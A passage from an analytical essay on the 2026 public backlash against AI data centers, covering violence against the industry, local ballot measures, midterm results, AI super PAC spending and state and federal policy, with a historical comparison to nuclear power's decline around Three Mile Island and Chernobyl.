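Outside these circles, some people celebrated. Transformer quotes Instagram users asking where they could contribute to the suspect's bail, and compares the reaction with the admiration some people expressed for Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. Such comments show that some people approve, but not how many, because people who are appalled or indifferent have less reason to post a joke.

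People have blamed both sides of the AI debate for this kind of anger. Some worry that people who believe AI will kill everyone may think violence is justified. Experts interviewed in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) point to the industry's habit of calling AI inevitable and disruptive, which they say can make people desperate. Transformer notes that climate activists have warned of an existential threat for decades without provoking the attacks one might expect, and suggests that political organizing gives angry people something else to do. There have been too few incidents to tell which of these factors matters most.

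### Whether violence costs a movement support

Research on other movements mostly finds that violence reduces public sympathy. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. To estimate the effect of violent protests, Wasow compared places that had more and less rain in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. Rain keeps people off the streets but has no obvious direct effect on how they vote in November, so this comparison can help separate the effect of violence from other causes. The violence appears to have moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans.

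*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) also found, in six experiments with 3,399 participants, that extreme tactics such as blocking highways or damaging property made people identify less with the activists and support their movement less.

There are exceptions. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Enos, Kaufman and Sands, 2019) found that support for spending on public schools rose after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that a faction with radical tactics can increase support for a moderate faction of the same movement, because the moderates look more reasonable by comparison. PauseAI could benefit this way if the public sees it as separate from the attackers, but his messages on its server make that harder.

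These studies mostly concern groups acting in public, so they may not apply well to one man acting alone at 4 a.m. or to an unidentified gunman. Also, few people in the experiments had reason to resent the targets, whereas most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies.

There is no sign so far that the attacks turned the public against the cause. Opposition to local data centers rose between Annenberg's two surveys, one taken before April and one after. But it might have risen further without the violence, and many respondents may never have heard of the shots fired in Indianapolis.

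Threats can also affect decisions without changing public opinion. A council member who fears for their family might reject a data center or leave office. A council that expects trouble might limit public comment, which would take away residents' peaceful outlet.

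## The 2026 elections and the response of governments

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot contests related to data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Bonatesta (2026) sorted the results in *Voters favored limiting data center development* for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.

| What voters did | Contests | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
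| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Required a public vote on large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
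| Refused rezoning or terms for a project | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected extra review of new developments | 1 | North Dakota |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of certain developments, including data centers and other industrial projects. Because the vote wasn't only about data centers, it is weak evidence that Harwood wants them.

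Nine of the other 40 results were only advisory, and many of the bans are partial. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that four Ohio communities banned only data centers using more than 25 megawatts. Those bans would still block the largest AI campuses. Project Jarvis in Florida, for example, would have used up to 40 times that much power.

Voters who are unsure about a ballot question often vote no, which keeps things as they are. This might explain some of the 13 defeats for measures that favored data centers, but it can't explain why 27 of the 28 proposed limits passed.

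The places that voted weren't a random sample. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so somebody cared enough to collect signatures. But the voters don't seem to have been unusually hostile. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) counted 265,967 votes on local measures, 77% of them for restrictions. In Annenberg's national summer survey, 81% of those who took a side on local data centers opposed them. Similar measures would therefore probably pass in many towns where nobody has yet proposed one.

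### Candidates who ran against data centers

Both parties used the issue. An NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centers between January and early September.

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won his Senate race after making data centers central to his campaign and calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham by 51.1% to 46.7% after running ads about "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), the ads portrayed Graham as more interested in promoting President Trump's data center than in reducing living expenses.

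Texas Democrats campaigned on data centers at several levels. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, had called on him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could act.

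In some places, voters raised the issue of data centers before candidates did. William Lawrence, a Democrat in Michigan's 7th Congressional District, told NPR that he wasn't thinking about data centers when he entered the race. Voters kept bringing them up, and developers proposed four in the district during his campaign. He beat two more moderate Democrats in the primary, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026).

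Candidates who took a harder line on data centers did not always win. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro, who said only that data centers should supply their own energy, beat the Republican candidate, Stacy Garrity, who promised a full pause on data center development (Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* covers both positions). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't.

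Reason's explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so Democrats found it harder to stand out. Another possibility is that Democrats used the message most where they expected a difficult race. In either case, comparing the two groups of Democrats doesn't show whether the ads worked.

### What political money achieved

Companies and executives spent heavily on the elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

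The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit doesn't spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

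| Race | Money from AI super PACs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million from Public First for Alex Bores, over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million from two pro-industry committees for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D), $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
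| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $274,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Every Republican in the table who faced a Democrat lost, whichever network spent money on the race, so party explains these results better than AI policy does. The New York primary wasn't a clear test of AI policy either. Bores co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of advanced AI, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

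Overall win rates are even less informative, because a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that candidates backed by Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The $64 million spent against Sherrod Brown also came from the cryptocurrency industry, so his victory wasn't a defeat for AI money.

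Leading the Future also turned to safe seats. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on such seats, and finished with just over $20 million of the roughly $100 million it started with. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the committees had realized how unpopular AI had become. In South Carolina, the money may even have helped Andrews, who attacked Graham over it.

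A super PAC influences legislators partly because they fear it will spend against them. The general election probably reduced that fear, but the New York primary is still a warning to Democrats who write AI safety laws.

### Whether the backlash helped Democrats win Congress

By November 6, 2026, Democrats had secured 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats. That day, in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, Aronoff (2026) called the result their biggest congressional landslide in half a century and pointed to a surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd District as a sign that data centers played a part. A year earlier, *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) made a similar case about elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia.

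In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), four survey researchers suggest that Republicans' connections to an unpopular industry contributed to their losses. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed building data centers in their communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans.

The survey shows that many voters had a reason to vote against Republicans, but it does not show that this changed their votes. A Republican who opposes a data center can still vote for the party, and most Democrats who oppose one would have voted for Democrats anyway.

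Voters also had other reasons to vote the same way. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists high prices, the Iran war's effect on gas prices and the tendency of the president's party to lose midterms. President Trump was also unpopular on most issues. These causes overlap, because Trump was the most prominent advocate of data centers and many people blamed data centers for their power bills. A voter angry about a power bill could be counted as evidence of a backlash against data centers, high prices and Trump.

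Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI "boosters". This doesn't mean much without the share of boosters among Republicans who won. On a scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), the average Republican in Congress scored 3.64 on data centers and the average Democrat 1.97. When Republicans lose many seats for any reason, most of the losers will be supporters of data centers.

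A better approach is to compare places with and without data center projects. In June, Politico's *The Data Center Boom Is Colliding With the Midterms* (2026) reported that 40 of 69 competitive House districts had data centers planned or under construction. The other 29 can serve as a comparison group:

effect = (swing to Democrats in districts with projects) − (swing in districts without)

National forces such as Trump's unpopularity affect both groups, so subtraction removes most of their influence. But 69 districts may be too few. If swings typically vary by 5 points between districts, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × 5 × √(1/40 + 1/29), or about 2.4 points. A 2-point effect could decide a close race but be indistinguishable from chance.

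Humans First, the conservative AI safety group, made a similar comparison using 1,540 counties in 16 states. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports that counties with large data centers moved 2.2 points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same states. The pattern appeared in 14 of the 16 states.

Developers don't choose counties at random, and they may prefer areas near growing cities that were already becoming more Democratic. Humans First accounted for past votes, population, race and recent voting trends when it looked at proposed projects in counties Trump had won by at least 20 points, and found that the gap there was 1.1 points. The group says this is an association and doesn't prove that data centers caused the shift.

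The memo also found that Republican vote totals fell by an extra 1.1% in strongly Republican counties with data centers, while Democratic totals didn't change significantly. Some Republicans may have stayed home, but in a county that usually splits 65 to 35, losing 1.1% of Republican votes would narrow the margin by only about half a point. The raw gap in these counties was 2.1 points, so Democrats probably gained some votes too, even if the gain was too small to measure reliably.

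Researchers could get a more convincing answer by comparing counties where a developer announced a project shortly before the election with counties where one did so shortly after. Developers would have chosen both groups of counties for similar reasons, but only voters in the first group would have known about the project. To separate the effect of power bills from that of other worries about prices, researchers could also compare neighboring precincts served by different utilities, only one of which had raised its rates.

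If the whole 2.2-point gap is a real effect on the margin between the parties, it could have decided some close races but is too small to explain the landslide. Andrews won South Carolina by 4.4 points, so she would still have won if every county there had moved 2.2 points back toward Graham. Comparing counties misses any statewide effect of advertising or electricity prices. Still, the other causes were strong enough that Democrats would probably have won Congress without the backlash.

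Officials may respond to the election even if data centers changed few votes, because they only need to believe that colleagues lost their seats over the issue.

### Government action on buildings

State governments began responding before the elections. New York's legislature passed a moratorium in the spring, and the state had adopted a one-year pause by September. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, The Blaze reported.

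The length of New York's pause may help it survive in court. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a temporary moratorium on development doesn't automatically count as taking an owner's property, which would require compensation. But it suggested that moratoria longer than a year deserve special skepticism.

Less than a year after praising Google's $40 billion investment in Texas data centers, Governor Abbott ended certain tax incentives and restricted data centers' use of water and energy. McDowell News' *Data center politics* reports that his order would temporarily halt about 1,800 projects. According to Northeastern University's *Republicans turn on data centers after GOP warns of election risk*, the order paused projects seeking access to the state power grid.

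The 1,800 projects represent far fewer buildings. *Resolved*, an essay for student debaters on data center moratoria, cites a former Google engineer's estimate that speculative requests for grid connections outnumber real data centers by five or ten to one. If that ratio applied in Texas, the order would have held up about 160 to 300 real projects. But this is one person's estimate, and Texas may be different.

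Elsewhere, some governors halted sales tax exemptions, and other states tried to make data centers pay for their own electricity supply or limit their water use, according to PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*. National Republicans looked for a compromise. Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* quotes a memo to AI companies from the party's Senate campaign committee. The memo, which was meant to influence the companies, argued that voters preferred a Republican who would allow data centers only with residents' approval, and only if they paid for their own utilities, over a Democrat who would stop construction.

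In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium in March 2026. Their bill would stop both new AI data centers and expansions of existing ones. *Resolved* summarizes its definition of an AI data center as a facility that meets either of two conditions:

- It is used for AI at scale.
- It exceeds 20 megawatts and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses advanced liquid cooling.

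Twenty megawatts can power about 1,000 racks at 20 kilowatts each, not counting cooling. The definition therefore covers many data centers far smaller than the gigawatt campuses that companies are building for frontier development. It also applies whether a data center is training a new model or running a chatbot.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to ensure that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in the gains, and that data centers don't raise utility prices or harm communities and the environment. The bill would thus restrict data center construction partly to force Congress to act on AI models. A resident who cares only about noise and a campaigner who worries about extinction could both support the moratorium but might disagree about when to lift it.

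The new Congress is unlikely to pass the bill over Trump's objection. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all are present. Democrats have far fewer seats than either requires.

The Trump administration, by contrast, is helping companies connect data centers to power plants and wants to build some data centers at former uranium enrichment sites. During the campaign, Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor" (Lumetta, *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*). He also promoted a "data center dividend", but Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that it appears to have backfired.

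### Government action on models

In Newsweek's scorecard, Republican and Democratic legislators were far apart on data centers but had similar average views on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security. A change in party control should therefore affect data center policy more than rules for AI models.

Much of the federal debate about AI models concerns preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state or local law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, Trump tried to achieve some of the same goals with an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration also asked for legislation, which it said should largely leave states' data center laws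 alone.

If Congress accepted the bargain, states could still block data centers but could lose much of their power to regulate what companies do in them. Preemption on those terms could greatly help a company that dislikes safety laws such as New York's RAISE Act, but it would do little for a developer whose project a county has refused.

The administration has also moved toward more federal oversight of advanced models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but argues that a licensing system exists in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced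 models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

These actions gave the government influence over releases but did not address power bills, water or noise. There is little evidence that public pressure caused the actions. Public opinion of AI in general had hardly changed, and officials had security reasons to want an early look at powerful models.

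Trump's tone on AI risk softened between September and November, more than his policy did. In September, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In October he announced an AI task force, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks after the election he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation". The shift began before the election, so the result can't have been its only cause.

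### Attention and demand

Political scientist Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) offers one explanation for why the AI industry has had more success with policy on models than on data centers. Culpepper uses "quiet politics" to mean decisions on issues that most voters ignore. Business usually gets its way on these issues because lawmakers rely on its expertise and face little other pressure, but its advantage shrinks when voters start paying attention.

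Tax breaks for data centers used to draw little attention because they were technical and few people knew what they cost. Within months of voters connecting data centers to their own bills, the Republican governor of Texas began to withdraw the incentives. Decisions about testing models before release still get much less public attention. *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, which makes it hard for voters to object to the terms.

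Organized opponents can sometimes defeat business, however, even when the public pays little attention. Few voters followed the Senate's 2025 vote on a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but the industry lost 99 to 1 after state officials and child safety groups fought the ban.

Action by governments can also reduce demand for more of it. Wlezien, who devised the model of salience described earlier, proposed in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) that people compare current policy with the policy they want:

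R = P* − P

P* is how much of a policy people want, P is how much they think they have, and R is their demand for more. Suppose a voter wants restrictions on data centers at level 6 on a ten-point scale and the state has them at level 2, so demand is 4. If the state adopts a pause that raises restrictions to level 5, demand falls to 1, even though the voter likes data centers no more than before.

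If support for new restrictions fell in New York during the pause, that would be poor evidence that the industry had won people over, since demand could return when the pause ends. A policy reduces demand for further restrictions only if people notice it and feel that it applies to them. A ban in one town does nothing for residents of the next, which may be why opposition stayed high nationally while hundreds of local governments restricted construction.

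If voters think of rules on buildings and rules on models as a single policy, a few highly visible pauses could reduce demand for safety rules without making any model safer. Annenberg's surveys suggest that people mostly distinguish between them, but the interviews ended in July, before the Texas freeze and most of the campaign.

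## Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

American utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors by 1975, when most Americans still wanted more of them. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted down four years later, so public fear after the accident can't have caused the initial drop in orders, though people often cite it as an example of the public stopping a powerful technology. The accident probably did make the reactors already under construction slower and more expensive to finish.

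### The accident and its harm

On March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The instruments misled the operators into thinking the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. *Three Mile Island Accident*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, attributes the accident to a combination of equipment malfunctions, design problems and worker errors.

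The Three Mile Island accident was the worst in the history of American commercial nuclear power, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found no detectable health effects. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that nearby residents received an average of 1.7 millirem of radiation, about what a person absorbs from natural sources in two days. The highest dose off the site was about 83 millirem, roughly the dose from two mammograms. Early estimates implied less than one extra cancer death among the 2.2 million people within 50 miles.

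The fear was much greater than the measured harm. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. The governor advised only pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, but well over 100,000 people left. In one national poll, 12% of Americans said they were extremely worried about their own or their family's safety.

### Orders collapsed before the accident

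Cohen and Lichter gave a version of the popular story in *Nuclear Power* in 1983. They wrote that there had been no new orders since the accident, and that activists, concerned citizens and the media had gained a growing role in decisions that professionals used to make. Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* quotes a 2006 magazine article that described the industry's decline after the accident as the "received wisdom", and disputes that view.

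Utilities ordered few reactors in the years just before the accident and none after it. The figures below come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Full-power licenses issued | Reactors operable at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 6 | 27 |
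| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 15 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 15 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 4 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 2 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 4 | 78 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 81 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 87 |
| 1985 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 96 |
| 1986 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 101 |

Utilities ordered 108 reactors from 1972 to 1974. Over the next four years they ordered 13 and canceled 37. Of the 124 cancellations recorded by 2003, 53 (43%) came before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) give a similar figure of 40% and argue that the industry faced serious economic problems before Three Mile Island.

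The cancellations after 1979 are still some evidence that the accident mattered. Poberejsky and Gex point out that utilities canceled 32 reactors that were already under construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Abandoning a half-built reactor costs far more than canceling a planned one.

The risk of cancellation also rose. At the end of 1974, utilities had 166 reactors on order that were neither licensed nor canceled. Over the next four years they ordered 13 more and canceled 37, or 21% of the combined 179. At the end of 1978 they had 125 unfinished reactors, and they canceled 48 of them (38%) over the next four years. An unfinished reactor was therefore nearly twice as likely to be canceled after the accident, but a recession and very high interest rates came at about the same time.

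Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today if the Three Mile Island accident had not happened. Their method, synthetic control, compares the real United States with an imaginary one built from a weighted average of other countries. It can't separate the accident's effect from the effects of anything else that affected the United States but not the other countries around 1979.

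Their estimate also looks too high given utilities' reactor orders. Even if utilities had finished all 71 reactors they canceled from 1979 onward, reaching the estimate would have required another 129 from new orders, at a time when utilities were canceling almost three reactors for each one they ordered.

### Slower demand and expensive money

US electricity generation roughly doubled in the ten years to 1973. It grew by only about a quarter in the next ten years, as higher energy prices encouraged people and companies to use less. A utility that ordered reactors in 1973 expecting demand to double again would have had far more capacity on order than it needed.

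Reactors suffered more than other plants from high interest rates because they are expensive to build and cheap to fuel. A utility has to borrow most of the money years before it can sell any power. If it spreads the building cost *C* evenly over *T* years and pays an interest rate *r*, then by the time the plant opens it owes

total = (C / T) × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / r

A reactor that costs $1 billion before interest ends up costing $1.16 billion if construction takes six years and interest is 6%. If construction takes 12 years and interest is 12%, the same reactor costs $2.01 billion. The interest rate that American banks charged their best corporate customers passed 20% in 1980.

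Delays also cost more when interest rates are higher. Stretching construction from 10 years to 12 adds about $90 million at 6% interest, but about $260 million at 12%. The blame therefore can't be divided neatly between protesters and regulators who caused delays and the economic conditions that made those delays so costly.

Some utilities also managed their projects badly. The Washington Public Power Supply System tried to build five plants at three sites using three different reactor designs, and the effort ended in one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history. Grunwald (2009), in *Three Mile Island at 30*, argues that cost overruns, delays and public outrage were already destroying the industry in the 1970s. Grunwald quotes *Forbes*, which later called the industry's collapse "the largest managerial disaster in business history".

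### How public opinion moved

The main academic account of public opinion is Rosa and Dunlap's *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994), which brings together several long series of polls. Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001) extends it and describes three stages: a large majority favored nuclear power before Three Mile Island, the public became ambivalent after the accident, and a large majority was opposed after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

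Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than 40 polls taken between April 1979 and January 1980. The pollster Harris had regularly asked whether people favored building more nuclear plants.

| When Harris asked | Lead of supporters over opponents |
| --- | --- |
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after the accident | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
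| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Support recovered most of the way within five months, then fell again when a presidential commission published its report on the accident. The second fall was almost as large as the first, although nobody had been exposed to more radiation. An official inquiry can evidently renew public concern after news coverage has faded.

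Support for nuclear power had begun to fall before the accident. Supporters had outnumbered opponents by three to one in the mid-1970s, but only by two to one in October 1978. That month, Harris also found for the first time that most people opposed a nuclear plant in their own community, by 56% to 35%. CBS News and *The New York Times* asked the same question shortly after the accident and found almost no change. *Resources* suggests that the earlier shift reduced the accident's effect on opinion, because many of the people the accident might have alarmed were already opposed.

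The wording of the questions affected people's answers as much as it does in polls about data centers. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions had been answered, but only 21% to 26% objected to new licenses if the government insisted on better safety standards. Between 15% and 20% wanted to close every plant and build no more.

It is less clear when a lasting majority turned against new plants. Rosa wrote in 2001 that Chernobyl had "crystallized opposition". But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, which also relies on Rosa's analysis, reports that Chernobyl had little effect. It says opposition had already grown strongly in the early 1980s, with much of the change coinciding with the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy* supports the earlier date, reporting that under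 30% of Americans favored new plants in the years before Chernobyl.

Reactor orders collapsed before public support did. The public had not yet turned against nuclear power in 1975, so a general loss of support can't have caused the collapse. Organized opponents may still have contributed, since a few people with a lawyer could contest a plant's license at hearings and in court even while most of the public approved of the plant.

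### How the accident slowed construction

After the accident, the NRC made sweeping changes to emergency planning, operator training, radiation protection and the design of equipment for human operators, and tightened its oversight, according to its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Utilities had to refit plants already under construction to meet the new requirements. Workers might take out pipes or cables they had just installed, then wait for engineers to produce new drawings.

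Licensing also slowed. In March 1979, President Carter was calling for faster licensing, but in April he said that the country should use nuclear power only "as a last resort". The NRC issued no full-power licenses that year. It licensed 51 reactors between 1980 and 1996, so utilities that were willing to finish their plants could still get them licensed. But after 1979 it issued no new construction permits for decades, so the two reactors it licensed in 1990 had been under construction for at least 11 years.

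The new emergency rules gave local governments a way to stop a finished plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, needed a workable evacuation plan. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that the area could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in planning. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The county had no power to license reactors, but a plan that relied on local police and roads was hard to believe without its cooperation. The plant, which cost more than $5 billion, received its full-power license in April 1989, but it shut down two months later under a deal with the state and never restarted.

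Local politics may have affected costs more generally. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more environmentalist politics, while coal plants did not. High wages or land prices in those states should have raised the cost of both types of plant, so the difference suggests that opposition played a part. The study describes its evidence as suggestive.

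### Why reactors became so expensive

Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in costs was avoidable. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs rose steeply, including for reactors finished before the accident. French costs rose much more slowly, and South Korean costs fell. The paper concludes that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology.

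Their figures are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if the plant had been built in one night. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in a 2017 reply that overnight costs hide much of what reactors cost, and that early experimental and demonstration reactors made the data misleading. In the example above, both reactors have an overnight cost of $1 billion, but one costs 73% more than the other by the time it opens. Overnight costs are useful for comparing engineering, but they leave out much of the cost added by delay, and delay is the main way protest makes reactors more expensive.

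*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the increase in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" items such as supervising workers, rather than to reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Later plants of the same design also tended to cost more than the first, the reverse of what usually happens in manufacturing.

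Regulation may explain more than the cost of the extra steel and concrete it required. When a crew has to wait for new drawings after a rule change, the delay appears in the accounts as low productivity. But poor management can also leave crews waiting, and the accounts alone don't show which caused the delay.

### Chernobyl and construction around the world

The Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986, was far worse. It destroyed a reactor, spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe and forced the evacuation of a large area. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied whether it slowed construction in 34 countries with nuclear power. In simplified form, they estimated

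growth = β × (after Chernobyl) + country effect

where growth is the yearly change in a country's number of operating reactors. The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, so β measures how much growth changed after the accident. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, it fell by 0.7 reactors per country per year. In the other 19 it did not change. When the researchers allowed each country to have its own long-term trend, growth fell in both groups, by 1.0 and 0.3.

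A drop of 0.7 reactors a year per country across 15 countries comes to about 10 reactors a year. Over nearly four decades, that would be close to the figure in Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, which says the world built nearly 400 fewer plants than earlier projections implied.

Makarin and colleagues argue that the fossil fuel industry exploited public fear of nuclear power. After Chernobyl, the industry's campaign contributions in the United States rose by about 40% relative to those of other companies. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially on close votes. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by coal miners' unions gave more speeches against nuclear power, but did not speak more about health in general. These comparisons suggest that public fear does more damage to a technology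 when an organized rival can profit from that fear.

The American part of the estimate is much less convincing. Makarin and colleagues count operating reactors, which reflect decisions made a decade or more earlier. They write that the number in the United States stopped growing after Chernobyl, but federal figures show it rising from 96 at the end of 1985 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished reactors they had ordered long before. The growth then ended because nobody had ordered a reactor since 1978, eight years before Chernobyl, though the accident may have kept utilities from ordering again.

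The same problem affects the estimate of deaths from air pollution. Makarin and colleagues use satellite data to calculate that the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide because countries burned more fossil fuels. They say nobody should take the number literally. About 141 million of those years, or 44%, were lost in the United States, where Chernobyl's effect is most doubtful. It is much more certain that fossil fuel pollution kills people and that reactors would have displaced some of it.

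France and South Korea kept building reactors. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government backed a program in which one state-owned utility built reactors to a few standard designs. France had 43 reactors by 1985. South Korea also relied on a state-owned utility and repeated designs, and it kept building after it became a democracy in 1987. Democracy alone therefore doesn't explain the slowdown elsewhere. Strong state support, repeated designs and a lack of other energy sources also seem to have helped these two countries keep building.

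Voters stopped nuclear power more directly elsewhere. Austria voted to ban it in 1978, and Italy ended its program after a referendum in 1987. Sweden voted in 1980 to phase out its reactors but didn't close the first one until 1999, when 82% of Swedes wanted to keep the existing reactors running.

### Coal, and safer existing reactors

Coal supplied most of the electricity that Americans had expected to get from new reactors. People who disliked nuclear power often accepted this at the time. After the accident, large majorities told pollsters they preferred coal, and especially solar energy, to nuclear power. Some leading environmentalists also preferred coal, at least until something better was available.

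Existing reactors, meanwhile, ran much better. In 1979 the industry founded an institute to inspect plants and spread good practice. The NRC says the changes it made after the accident significantly improved safety. No other American commercial reactor has melted down since, though meltdowns are so rare that this is weak evidence of improvement.

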